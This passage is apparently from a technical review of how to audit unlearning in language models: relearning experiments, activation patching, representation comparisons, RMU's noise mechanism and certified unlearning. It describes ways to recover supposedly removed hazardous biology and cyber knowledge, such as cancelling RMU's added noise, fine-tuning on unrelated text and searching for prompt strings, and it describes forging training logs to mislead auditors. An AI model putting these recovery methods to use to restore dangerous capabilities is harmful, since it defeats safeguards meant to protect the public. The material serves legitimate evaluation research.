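Two controls make the result more convincing. In the first, the researchers generated random birthdays for invented people and used a model that had never seen them. After fine-tuning on some of the birthdays, the model scored at most 31.2% on the rest, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Because 31.2% was the best score the researchers could get, part of the difference is probably luck.

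In the second, a positive control, they taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the information had to be in the untouched layers. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 83%, so the test can detect this kind of hidden knowledge.

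The one exception also came from the birthdays. When the whole network could be changed, the recovery rate stayed high after RMU but was below 35%, close to guessing, after the other two methods. (An earlier version of the preprint reported recovery here too, but the result changed once some names that accidentally had more than one birthday were fixed.) Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to remove. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model fictitious facts and then have it unlearn them, make unlearning methods look better than they are. However, they tried only one dataset of this kind.

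A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the information was removed, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not restore the others. The design also covers only facts. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of a capability that is hard to split into independent pieces, and a biosecurity auditor would worry about many skills of this kind.

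### RMU against filtered models

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used models trained on filtered data as a baseline for measuring relearning. They trained language models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to produce one that knew no biology. A weak filter removed the articles that a classifier had labelled as biology, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They applied RMU to a model trained on the unfiltered data.

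Selective gradient masking localises biology knowledge during training. In each layer, it reserves one of 32 attention heads (which move information between words) and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. Text labelled as biology can change only the reserved weights. The network has to process some of the other text with those weights switched off. After training, the developer sets them to zero.

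The researchers then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of the unfiltered model.

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens | Steps relative to strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 0.93 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 1.00 |
| Localised, then deleted | 350 | 92 million | 1.00 |

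The RMU model needed a seventh as much training as the strictly filtered model, so most of what it had learned about biology was probably still in its weights. By this measure, the localised model was indistinguishable from the strictly filtered one.

The ratios are fairly coarse because all the step counts are multiples of 25. If the researchers checked the loss every 25 steps, RMU's model crossed the threshold somewhere between steps 25 and 50, and the strictly filtered model took between 6.5 and 14 times as long. The weakly and strictly filtered models differ by a single 25-step interval.

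The choice of reference could also affect the result, because the strictly filtered model has learned little medicine or chemistry. An unlearned model that retains both might learn biology faster even if it had no biology left. The weakly filtered model is a fairer reference in this respect, although its other training articles probably still contain some biology. RMU's ratio to the weakly filtered model is 0.15, so the conclusion is the same with either reference.

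Shilov and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. They measure how well their models predict text rather than whether the models can answer dangerous questions, and they say the models are too small for benchmarks like WMDP to be meaningful.

### Using the whole curve

The step at which a model crosses a threshold is only one point on its relearning curve, so a ratio based on that step doesn't show whether the loss fell unusually fast at first. In one comparison, the localised model's biology loss initially fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, then followed the same path. Shilov and colleagues infer that their method had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

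If a relearning curve plots the loss on each new passage before the model trains on it, the area under the curve is the length of the text's online code. The area between the curves of a reference model and an unlearned model is how many fewer bits the code takes when training starts from the unlearned model's weights. If the reference model's loss were higher by an average of 0.2 bits per token over 92 million tokens, the difference would be about 18 million bits. Most relearning studies measure loss or accuracy on a separate test set, and many repeat the training text, so the area under their curves is only analogous to a code length.

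Bits saved are hard to interpret without a scale. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues built one by training ordinary models on English children's stories with varying amounts of Spanish mixed in, and recording how well each predicted Spanish. They then used their localisation method on a model whose training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network.

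This comparison involved no relearning, so knowledge that a model has but doesn't use would count as missing. An auditor could fix that by comparing relearning curves instead. She would fine-tune the unlearned model and several reference models, each already trained on a known amount of the removed material, and find the reference model whose curve best matched the unlearned model's. The reference models trained on only part of the material would also show how little remaining knowledge her test can detect.

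### Ten thousand steps on filtered models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues ran a longer relearning test on larger models. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of 6,178 listed terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory methods. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Their weak filter removed the same documents in the main stage, but in a shorter final stage a classifier checked the flagged documents and restored some of them.

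The researchers first had to fix their tests. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of its 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question. They removed those 405 questions and built a second test, in which the model never sees the four options together and is scored on which answer it gives the highest probability. The table gives accuracy before any fine-tuning.

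| Model | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% |

The filtered models score at chance on the second test but well above 25% on the first, so 25% would be the wrong target for an unlearned model on the first test.

Filtering might also have removed so many exam-style documents that the models could no longer handle the format. To check, the researchers fine-tuned two models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice items, after removing any that contained listed terms. The unfiltered model gained 2.1 points on the biology questions and the weakly filtered model gained 2.0. The gap between them hardly changed, so a lack of exam-style training data doesn't explain it.

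The relearning test then used up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to the benchmark. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues report that these models outperformed safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten. The longest fine-tuning run in each of the earlier studies they list ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps, so a claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" means little without the amount of fine-tuning tested. They also note that 10,000 steps isn't very many in absolute terms, although good text on genuinely dangerous subjects may be hard to obtain.

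In a second test, the models were trained on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The filtered models' biology scores didn't change. But circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text, quickly stopped working. This is good evidence that the circuit-broken models still had the knowledge, because the articles didn't teach it and the filtered models, which lacked it, gained nothing from them.

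To test whether models could use information supplied at run time, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, performing about the same as the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

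When given a passage on the subject, the filtered models could answer questions about it, so their poor closed-book scores reflect missing facts and not a general inability to handle biology. This open-book result supports the claim that the facts are missing from the weights. It also means that removing facts offers little protection when a user can look them up and paste them in.

### When the test supplies the answers

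Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that the test itself partly causes some recoveries. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors and fine-tuned the language model Phi-1.5 on up to 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it couldn't have known anything about these authors and must have learned patterns that the questions share. In a model that had undergone unlearning, the same rise would have looked like a failure to forget.

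O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology papers that another model had rewritten to contain false information, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. The models' scores often went up instead. The researchers suspect that the text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions, since false statements shouldn't teach true facts.

The remedy is to give the reference model exactly the same fine-tuning. If an unlearned model's accuracy rises from 30% to 60% and the reference model's rises from 30% to 45%, the fine-tuning itself can account for 15 points of the rise, and only the other 15 are evidence of residual knowledge. Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment passes this check, because the model that had never seen the birthdays stayed close to chance.

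The objection is weaker when the fine-tuning data is tiny. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which a model unlearned with RMU scored 29.9% on WMDP-Bio, then 62.4% after fine-tuning on five samples of text it was supposed to retain. The original model scored 64.4%. Five samples can't contain the answers to the 400 or so extra questions the model got right. They might have led it to use a shortcut, but always choosing the longest answer would have scored only 46%.

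Feng and colleagues also extend the objection to prompts. In the same work, Łucki and colleagues used a computer search to find a 100-token string that raised accuracy to nearly 55% when placed before each question. A string of that length can hold about 1,500 bits, and Feng and colleagues estimate that the correct answers amount to about 1,430 bits, so the string itself might contain the answers. Their estimate is too high, because guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right. Reaching 55% on 1,300 four-choice questions takes only about 380 bits.

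The string has room for the answers, but the search would still have to put them there. The search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits, so information about the other answers would have to come from a model. The search used the original model, which still had the knowledge, as a guide to what the unlearned model's activations should look like. A string found this way could therefore carry information from the original model into the unlearned one. An auditor can rule this out by keeping the original model, and anything derived from it, out of the recovery procedure.

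To support their argument, Feng and colleagues trained a small model until it had memorised the test, then used that model and seven questions to search for a string. Putting the string before the questions raised the score of an ordinary copy of the model from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have conveyed the memorised answers, or it may just have made models better at multiple choice. Repeating the search with a copy that hadn't memorised the test would have distinguished between these explanations.

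They recommend that evaluators declare an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add. They acknowledge that nobody has a good way to measure how much information fine-tuning adds. Using a matched reference model makes this measurement less important, since both models receive the same information.

### The format of the answers

How much a model appears to recover also depends on how its answers are scored. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models and scored them in two ways on the same WMDP-Bio questions. Accuracy tended to return to its original level when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, especially for models unlearned with NPO. A string of tokens that gave 53.9% accuracy by letter gave 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer.

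Models tended to need fewer samples to relearn when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data, such as exam questions in both cases. An evaluator who uses a different format will get a ratio that is too close to 1.

Feng and colleagues conclude that evaluators should report results for every format in which people might use the model. Recovery in a single format shows that the knowledge was still in the weights, provided the reference model does not improve by a similar amount. If the knowledge returns only on multiple-choice questions, the model may be able to recognise the answer but not produce it.

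### Sentence form and topic

Text about the same topic as the removed knowledge seems a natural choice for fine-tuning. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, BLUR, with relearning texts at three levels of relevance. For a model that has unlearned Harry Potter, these are a passage about the character, general text about wizards and magic, and meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler. The more relevant texts appeared to restore more of the removed knowledge.

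Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found two problems with this comparison. The texts differed in length, so a single pass through each gave some models more training steps than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a score taken at the end could miss the peak. When they gave every text the same number of steps and used the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On Harry Potter, the filler restored about as much as the other two texts, and since it contains nothing about Harry Potter, the restored knowledge must have come from the model.

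They then separated the effect of topic from that of sentence form. Using TOFU, they made a model unlearn ten fictitious authors and asked it for the authors' full names. One relearning set had other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other had the full-name questions in the same wording, but about different authors. The second set was textually more similar to the target questions (0.45 against 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1).

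Training on the set with the same wording consistently restored more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, it brought names back within a few updates, while training on the set about the same authors restored none. This is surprising because the questions about the same authors mention their names.

Yoon and colleagues explain this by looking at which words unlearning suppresses. An answer in TOFU consists of a stock phrase ("The full name of the author is ...") followed by a name. During unlearning, the model's loss rose much more on the stock phrase than on the name. Training on other answers with the same phrase teaches the model to produce the phrase again, and it then produces the name as well.

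For an auditor, this is useful. Text that matches the removed material in form but not in content adds little information and seems to be the more sensitive test. It also means that a failed recovery with topical text is weak evidence of removal. (Similarity of form doesn't explain everything, though. The three BLUR texts on Harry Potter scored between 0.18 and 0.19, a difference too small to carry much weight.)

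As a remedy, the researchers in the same study had a language model paraphrase the questions before unlearning so that they no longer shared one sentence pattern. Gradient ascent then suppressed names and stock phrases about equally, and after 50 unlearning steps, fine-tuning on the set with the same wording recovered nothing. The names may have been removed, or the test may no longer match how unlearning suppressed them. TOFU's facts also come from fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove.

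### Models that are hard to train

A model can also relearn slowly while still containing the knowledge. Unlearning might damage a network so that it learns everything slowly, and some methods deliberately make fine-tuning harder. In either case, the model could need as much text as the reference. A ratio well above 1 is a warning sign, since a model that had only lost the material shouldn't learn it more slowly than one that never saw it.

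Sometimes a model relearns slowly only under certain training settings. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning by adding noise to a model's representations of harmful text. After an unusually thorough search over settings, they fine-tuned the RepNoise model to an accuracy as high as the best they could get by fine-tuning the original model. An auditor should therefore tune the settings separately for each model and compare their best results, because under fixed settings a model that merely resists fine-tuning could appear to have lost the information.

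Shilov and colleagues tested whether their localised model relearned slowly because it was a slightly worse model overall. They repeated the fine-tuning from earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, saved at 8,000 and 8,500 of about 9,700 training steps, whose loss on general topics roughly matched the localised model's. The localised model still took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one, so general weakness doesn't account for its slow relearning.

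Two models with the same loss can still differ in how fast they learn. A more direct control would be to teach both models something that neither has seen, such as invented facts about fictional organisms, and calculate

adjusted ratio = relearning ratio for the removed knowledge / learning ratio for the invented facts

Suppose an unlearned model needs as much text as the reference model to learn the removed biology, but three times as much as the reference model to learn the invented facts. The adjusted ratio is then 1/3, which suggests that leftover knowledge was offsetting damage to the model's ability to learn. The invented facts should resemble the removed material in subject and wording, because a method like RepNoise may slow learning only on text that looks hazardous.

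## Comparing the internals of unlearned models

The result of a relearning test depends on how well the auditor trains the model. Other tests skip this training and compare the model's activations or weights with those of the original model or a reference model. These tests easily detect differences between models, but a difference can have causes other than leftover information, so it matters whether the researchers also ran each test on a model that never had the information.

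### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one model into another partway through a computation, which the second model then finishes. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses it to measure how deeply a model has forgotten something. The method requires three models of the same design: the original, the unlearned model and a reference model.

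Suppose the answer to a question contains an author's name. The test covers only the tokens of the name, since any of the models can predict the stock phrase around it. It has four steps:

1. Run the original model on the question and its correct answer, and record the log-probability of the name.
2. At one layer, replace the activations that predict the name with the reference model's activations. Call the resulting fall in log-probability Δ_ref.
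3. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations, and call the fall Δ_unl.
4. Divide Δ_unl by Δ_ref, and limit the ratio to between 0 and 1.

The final score averages this ratio over the layers where Δ_ref is above 0.05, giving more weight to layers with a larger Δ_ref. A score of 0 means the unlearned model's activations work as well in the original model as the original's own. A score of 1 means they work no better than those of a model that never saw the fact.

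In one example, the unlearning method had trained the model to say "I don't know", and the correct answer was "historical fiction". At layer 13, the reference model's activations lowered that answer's log-probability by 1.30 and the unlearned model's lowered it by 0.30, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.21. The logit lens, a simpler method that applies the model's output step directly to a middle layer's activations, gave 0.80. Unlearning had apparently changed the activations into a form that the original model's remaining layers could decode but the output step alone couldn't.

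Lee and colleagues checked the score on models known to lack the information. They trained 30 small Llama models with TOFU's forget set and 30 without it. Given a random model from each group, the score ranked the two correctly 97.1% of the time, more often than any of the 19 other measures they tried. The best cut-off between the groups was 0.77. A model trained on only half of the forget set scored about 0.5. All of these tests used TOFU, whose facts models learn through fine-tuning.

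A single score can hide large differences between types of question. One model trained to say "I don't know" scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on everything else, including names and book titles.

A low score could also have another explanation, because the receiving model already contains the fact. The patched activations might identify which author the question is about, and the receiving model could then produce the name from its own weights. Step 2 reduces this problem, since the reference model's activations could trigger the name in the same way. But the unlearned model's activations could still carry cues about the author that the reference model never learned.

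*TULIP* (Kim, Shen et al., 2026) avoids the ambiguity by patching in the other direction. The receiving model had never seen TOFU's forget set. On its own, it predicted 61% of the answer tokens, many of which are easy to guess. When given one vector of the original model's activations at each token, it predicted all of them. The receiving model couldn't have supplied the missing facts, so the vectors must have contained what it needed. Patching is nearly guaranteed to work at the last layer, where only the output step remains, but it often worked from an earlier layer, which varied widely between tokens. An auditor could patch in activations from an unlearned model in the same way.

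Unlearning can also produce a high score by scrambling the activations, so that the original model can't use whatever information they still contain. The ratio stops at 1, so scrambled activations can score the same as clean ones. Lee and colleagues suggest also monitoring the model's general abilities, but a method that scrambles only forget-set text would pass that check too. A passing score therefore shows only that the original model gets no more from the unlearned model's activations than from the reference model's.

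Without a reference model, an auditor can still use step 3 alone. That step ranked 150 unlearned models almost exactly as the full score did (rank correlation 0.994), but it has no fixed scale, so she can't use it to judge whether any single model passes.

### Distance from a retrained model

Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, skip the patching and compare activations directly. For each record, they calculate the cosine similarity between its activations in the unlearned model and in a model retrained without the forget set. The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Their main measure is

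M₂ = mean similarity of forgotten records − median similarity of retained records

If M₂ is zero, the two models agree as closely on the forgotten records as on the retained ones. Cosma and Finke treat a negative value as a sign of residual memorisation.

The main experiments used small networks trained on ten datasets of tabular records, such as census and medical data. Four unlearning methods passed the usual tests of outputs. M₂ was negative for all 12 combinations of method and forget set size, and statistically significant in 10. But the values were tiny, between −0.0008 and −0.0047.

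The definition of M₂ alone could produce gaps of this size. A few retained records have unusually low similarity, which pulls the retained mean below the retained median, so a random sample of retained records would also tend to have a negative M₂. When Cosma and Finke subtracted the mean instead of the median, the number of significant results on a simpler test fell from 12 to 3, and five values changed sign.

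Cosma and Finke ran M₂ on pairs of retrained models, neither of which had seen the forgotten records, and the values were centred roughly on zero. This check doesn't rule out the explanation above, because the models in each pair started from different random weights, while the main experiments compared models that started from the same ones. Average similarity was only 0.43 between models with different starting weights, against 0.99 between original and retrained models with the same ones. M₂ also turned positive for three of the four methods when the networks trained on small batches of data, as most networks do. Cosma and Finke consider it unsuitable for the largest models.

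Another of their measures, M₄, needs no reference model. For each forgotten record, the auditor finds the most similar retained record inside the unlearned model, then ranks that similarity among the corresponding similarities for retained records. If forgotten records resemble retained records as closely as retained records resemble each other, the average rank should be 0.5. A higher average is supposed to indicate memorisation, and a lower one that unlearning has moved the forgotten records too far from the retained ones.

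Retrained models show that 0.5 is not always the right target for M₄. Within each tabular dataset, retrained and unlearned models had similar M₄ values, so departures from 0.5 mostly reflected the data. On photographs of faces, M₄ was as high as 0.94 before unlearning, which Cosma and Finke interpret as a sign of memorised identities. They report no M₄ for a model trained without those people, and M₂, which uses such a model, was close to zero. An M₄ of exactly 0.5 would show only that forgotten records are neither unusually close to nor unusually far from the retained ones.

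### Similarity, direction and subspace

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, allow for the differences between training runs by using ten retrained models instead of one. In their main experiment, image classifiers had to unlearn one of ten classes, airplanes. They compared the activations just before the output in three ways:

- **Similarity.** For each network, they calculate how alike its activations are for every pair of images. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well two networks' results match, with 1 as a perfect match. Rotating all the activations doesn't change it, so the networks can start from different random weights.
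- **Direction.** They calculate the average shift in activations from the original model to the unlearned one, and from the original to a retrained one. The cosine between the two shifts shows whether unlearning moved the activations the way retraining does.
- **Subspace.** They split each activation vector into the part along the retraining shift and everything else, then calculate CKA for each part.

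Measuring similarity and direction on both forgotten and retained images gives six measurements. Comparisons among the ten retrained models set the normal range for each. Another retrained model, the control, was within the range on five measurements and inconclusive on the sixth. Six of the seven unlearning methods were outside the range on all six measurements. The seventh was outside on four and inconclusive on two.

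The table compares some of the methods with two simpler tests: a linear probe and relearning from five airplane images. Relearning ended when the model recognised 90% of test airplanes.

| Model | Airplanes recognised | Linear probe, airplanes | CKA, airplanes | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 0.58 | – |
| Retrained | 0% | 45.1% | 0.80 | 44–48 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 0.52 | 4–5 |
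| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 0.60 | 25–35 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 0.09 | not reached |

The retrained model had not been trained on any images labelled as airplanes, yet the probe correctly classified 45.1% of airplanes from its activations. An auditor who expected a clean model to score 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes, would have failed the model.

SCRUB matched the retrained model on the probe but failed the other measures. On retained images, it moved the activations nearly perpendicular to the retraining shift and slightly against it (a cosine of −0.28, compared with 0.54 for the control). Its fast relearning is poor evidence of leftover knowledge, because by the time it recognised 90% of the airplanes, it classified none of the other test images correctly. It was probably calling everything an airplane. SSD provides better evidence of leftover knowledge, because it relearned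 faster than the retrained models and still classified about 80% of the other images correctly.

Low similarity shows that unlearning produced a different network than retraining would have, which matters if the claim is that the deleted records have no influence. It evidently doesn't measure how easily someone can recover the class, because the Amnesiac network had by far the lowest similarity in the table but never relearned airplanes within the allotted training. Damage to the network can also cause low similarity. A method that cut accuracy on the retained classes to 28% failed every measurement too.

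Yong and colleagues stress that a passing result means only that their measurements found no mismatch. CKA depends mainly on the directions in which activations vary most, so it would hardly change if the network encoded the forgotten label in a coordinate with very small values.

### Concept vectors in the weights

Activations depend on the inputs that the auditor chooses. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) avoid this by reading the weights themselves. Each layer of a language model includes a feed-forward block, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

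output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The vectors v are part of the model's weights, while the coefficients m depend on the input. Multiplying one of the vectors by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the highest-scoring tokens are "virus", "capsid" and "strain", the vector is probably a concept vector for virology. The auditor repeats the calculation after unlearning to see whether the same tokens still score highest.

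Lee and colleagues report that Hong and colleagues found such traces still present after unlearning. A related 2024 study by Hong, Zou and colleagues found that unlearning by fine-tuning had changed the coefficients in the last layers but left the vectors intact, which may explain why the traces remained. The model doesn't use a vector whose coefficient is close to zero, but further training could raise the coefficient again.

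If the words no longer stood out, that would show only that this vector had changed. The model could still spread the concept over many vectors, none of which is readable alone. It is also hard to know what a clean result should look like without a reference model.

### RMU and the WMDP questions

These tests can disagree about the same unlearning method, and RMU is the clearest example. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced both RMU and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), whose questions include 1,273 on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. RMU trains on documents about these subjects, and the questions then test whether the model can still use the knowledge in another format.

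RMU minimises

average of ‖h(x) − cu‖² over hazardous text + α × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over other text

h(x) is the activation vector at one chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the same vector in the original model. The developer draws the direction u at random once and keeps it fixed throughout training. c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets how strongly the method preserves the original activations on other text. Training updates only the chosen layer and the two before it.

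*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) compares RMU with a new method, ELM, on the language model Zephyr-7B. RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4% to 30.5% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.3% to 27.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, the broad exam benchmark, fell by only one point.

They also trained linear probes on the activations for the WMDP questions. The probes' accuracy was low at every layer after both RMU and ELM. An auditor who relied on linear probes would have concluded that RMU had removed the knowledge from the network's representations.

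The lengths of the activation vectors showed a different pattern. On hazardous text, both methods produced abnormal lengths in the early layers. With ELM, the lengths returned to normal in the middle layers, but with RMU they stayed abnormal throughout. The RMU model's writing on hazardous subjects was also much less fluent than the original model's, with a perplexity of 24.8 compared with 6.0, as measured by another language model. Lack of knowledge alone wouldn't cause this, because a model never trained on text about virology should still be able to write normal sentences about it.

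### Removing the noise

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) examined the same Zephyr-7B model and found that the RMU model adds a large, nearly constant vector to its activations when the prompt is hazardous. This vector overwhelms the other information in the activations, so the model outputs gibberish. On other prompts, the model behaves almost normally.

They then cancelled the noise inside the model without retraining. The model wrote coherently again and regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on the biology questions and 45% of what it had lost on cybersecurity. Using Gandikota and colleagues' figures, that would put its accuracy at roughly 55% on biology and 35% on cybersecurity.

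The original model was used to help identify the noise, so some of the answers may have come from that model. This is unlikely, because cancelling one fixed component for each subject could hardly supply the answers to hundreds of separate questions. Most of the knowledge must already have been in the unlearned model.

But a substantial part wasn't recovered, and for cybersecurity it was more than half. Arditi and Chughtai suspect that RMU turned some components that used to contribute knowledge into sources of noise, so their old contribution was really lost. Their preliminary tests were inconclusive. Another possibility is that the missing part is still in the model and this one intervention failed to recover it.

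### How RMU's results fit together

Models unlearned with RMU have a low probe score, show a residual of only 0.08 bits in Goel and colleagues' audit, and relearn very quickly. These results come from different models and datasets, but RMU's mechanism shows how one model could produce all three.

The noise can lower the probe's score in two ways. Many language models rescale their activations to a standard length before each layer's calculations. If the noise is 20 times as long as the rest of the vector, rescaling shrinks the rest to about a twentieth of its usual size, and a probe trained on limited data may miss it. The noise can also prevent later layers from retrieving the answer. In that case, the answer is missing from the activations, but the weights could still produce it from a clean input.

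The 0.08 bits also describe activations, but for a different label, whether an input belongs to the forget set. The figure is surprisingly low, because noise that appears only on forget-set text should make that text easy to identify. Perhaps the noise also affected similar-looking questions about TOFU's other authors, or the two linear classifiers failed to use it. The figure doesn't measure how many facts remain in the weights.

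Fine-tuning is fast because it only has to stop the noise, which can restore many facts at once without teaching them again. RMU alters only three of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers, so the other 29 keep their original weights. This fits Shilov and colleagues' finding that a model unlearned with RMU regained its biology knowledge in 50 steps, while a model trained on strictly filtered data needed 350.

In Lee and colleagues' activation patching tests on TOFU, the best version of RMU scored 0.67, below their cut-off of 0.77 but well above zero. Even this score may overstate how much RMU removed, since noisy activations lower the original model's predictions whether or not the facts are still there.

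For a published model, the successful recoveries matter more than the low probe score and the low residual, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the noise or fine-tune the model. Li and colleagues were mainly considering a different attacker. One of them, replying to Arditi and Chughtai, explained that the paper had focused on people who fine-tune a model through a developer's service, after which the developer can apply unlearning. Another pointed out that the paper had reported RMU's weakness against attackers with access to the model's internals.

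### Recovery after other unlearning methods

Experiments from 2026 applied similar tests to six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first test removed the component that unlearning had added to the activations on hazardous prompts. The second fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology. Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 73% on the WMDP biology questions.

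| Method | After unlearning | Component removed | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28% | 54% | 70% |
| ILU-RMU | 34% | 58% | 58% |
| NPO | 27% | 56% | 49% |
| IDK-AP | 35% | 42% | 40% |
| Gradient difference | 26% | no confirmed recovery | 54% |
| NPO-ILU | 27% | no confirmed recovery | 44% |

ILU is an addition meant to help unlearning persist through later fine-tuning, and IDK-AP trains the model to say that it doesn't know. Removing random components caused no significant recovery, so the gains in the third column depend on which components are removed.

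For gradient difference and NPO-ILU, removing the component recovered nothing that the experiments could confirm. But both models scored much higher after training on mathematics, so an auditor who only tested removing the component might have wrongly concluded that these two methods had removed the knowledge.

The rise is hard to interpret in both cases. Gradient difference had damaged the whole model, which scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Training on mathematics raised that score from 25% to 55%, so part of the gain in biology may come from the model regaining its ability to answer exam questions. The NPO-ILU model chose more correct answers after the training but still wrote incoherent text. The experiments included no reference model.

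IDK-AP recovered least among the four methods that responded to both tests. Its 5-to-7-point gains could mean that it removed knowledge more thoroughly, or that neither test could reach the knowledge that remained.

The experiments also tested whether RMU-style unlearning only makes a model refuse to answer. In the ILU-RMU model, the researcher found a component that controlled refusal. Removing it cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but accuracy on the biology questions didn't improve. Removing a different component from the same model raised its score by 24 points, although the first result alone would have looked like good evidence that the information was gone.

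Multiple-choice scores may exaggerate these recoveries. In a small sample of answers that became correct once the noise was gone, the models' written explanations supported the chosen answer only 40% of the time for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. The rates were only 63% and 60% for questions the models had answered correctly throughout, so some of the poor explanations reflect general damage from unlearning.

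## Proving how the model was made

If a developer never trained a model on certain records, those records can't have influenced it, and no future test can show otherwise. Some researchers therefore look for evidence of how a developer made a model instead of testing the finished model. An auditor still has to check that the developer followed the stated procedure and that the excluded records contained everything from which the model could learn the harmful information.

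### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a model's weights can't show which data produced them. Each step of ordinary training computes a weight change for each record in a batch and applies the average of those changes. Two different batches can have almost the same average.

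Suppose a developer must remove one record and has kept a training log, which lists the batch used at each step and the weights before and after it. A verifier checks the log by repeating each step and comparing the result with the recorded weights. She has to allow a small error because rounding differs between computers. A dishonest developer can therefore replace each logged batch that contains the record with one that doesn't but gives nearly the same update. The model hasn't changed, but the log now describes a valid training run without the record. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

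Forging is easier with large batches. The average over b records typically differs from the overall mean by an amount proportional to 1/√b, so large batches all give similar updates. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, a simple random search reproduced updates to within about 10⁻⁶. Even when all substitutes came from a pool of 1,000 images, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴. They forged a sample of individual steps and acknowledge that a stricter verifier might catch the attack.

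"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that neither a model's weights nor a log of those weights during training can prove that a developer left out a record. Similarity to a model trained without the record isn't proof either, because the original model may already be that similar. The paper concludes that an auditor can check only that the developer ran a particular algorithm.

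A forged log also doesn't show that the model lacks information about the record. The developer picks each substitute batch to imitate an update that used the record, so the choice can carry information about the record. Choosing one of 1,024 candidate batches can convey up to 10 bits per step.

### Exact and certified unlearning

The simplest method of exact unlearning is to delete the records and train again from new random weights. Another method takes less computation. It splits the data into parts, trains a separate network on each and combines their predictions, so deleting one record requires retraining only one network. This would save little computation when removing a hazard category, because its records would probably be spread over all the parts.

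Certified unlearning allows a small, bounded difference from a reference procedure that never receives the records to be forgotten. Let U be the unlearned model and R the model that the reference procedure produces. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, use a definition that amounts to requiring, for every set S of possible models,

P(U is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(R is in S) + δ

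P(R is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(U is in S) + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness in training and unlearning. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an outcome that has a 1% chance under the reference procedure has a chance of between 0.905% and 1.105% after unlearning, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. Someone who is given one of the two models at random can correctly guess which one it is at most 52.5% of the time. This limit rises to 73% with ε = 1 and to over 99% with ε = 5.

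Because S could be the set of models from which a given attack recovers a given fact, the guarantee covers every probe, prompt and fine-tuning run, including those not yet invented. Adding noise to representations gives a similar guarantee, but only against people who can't access the weights.

### Which models the proofs cover

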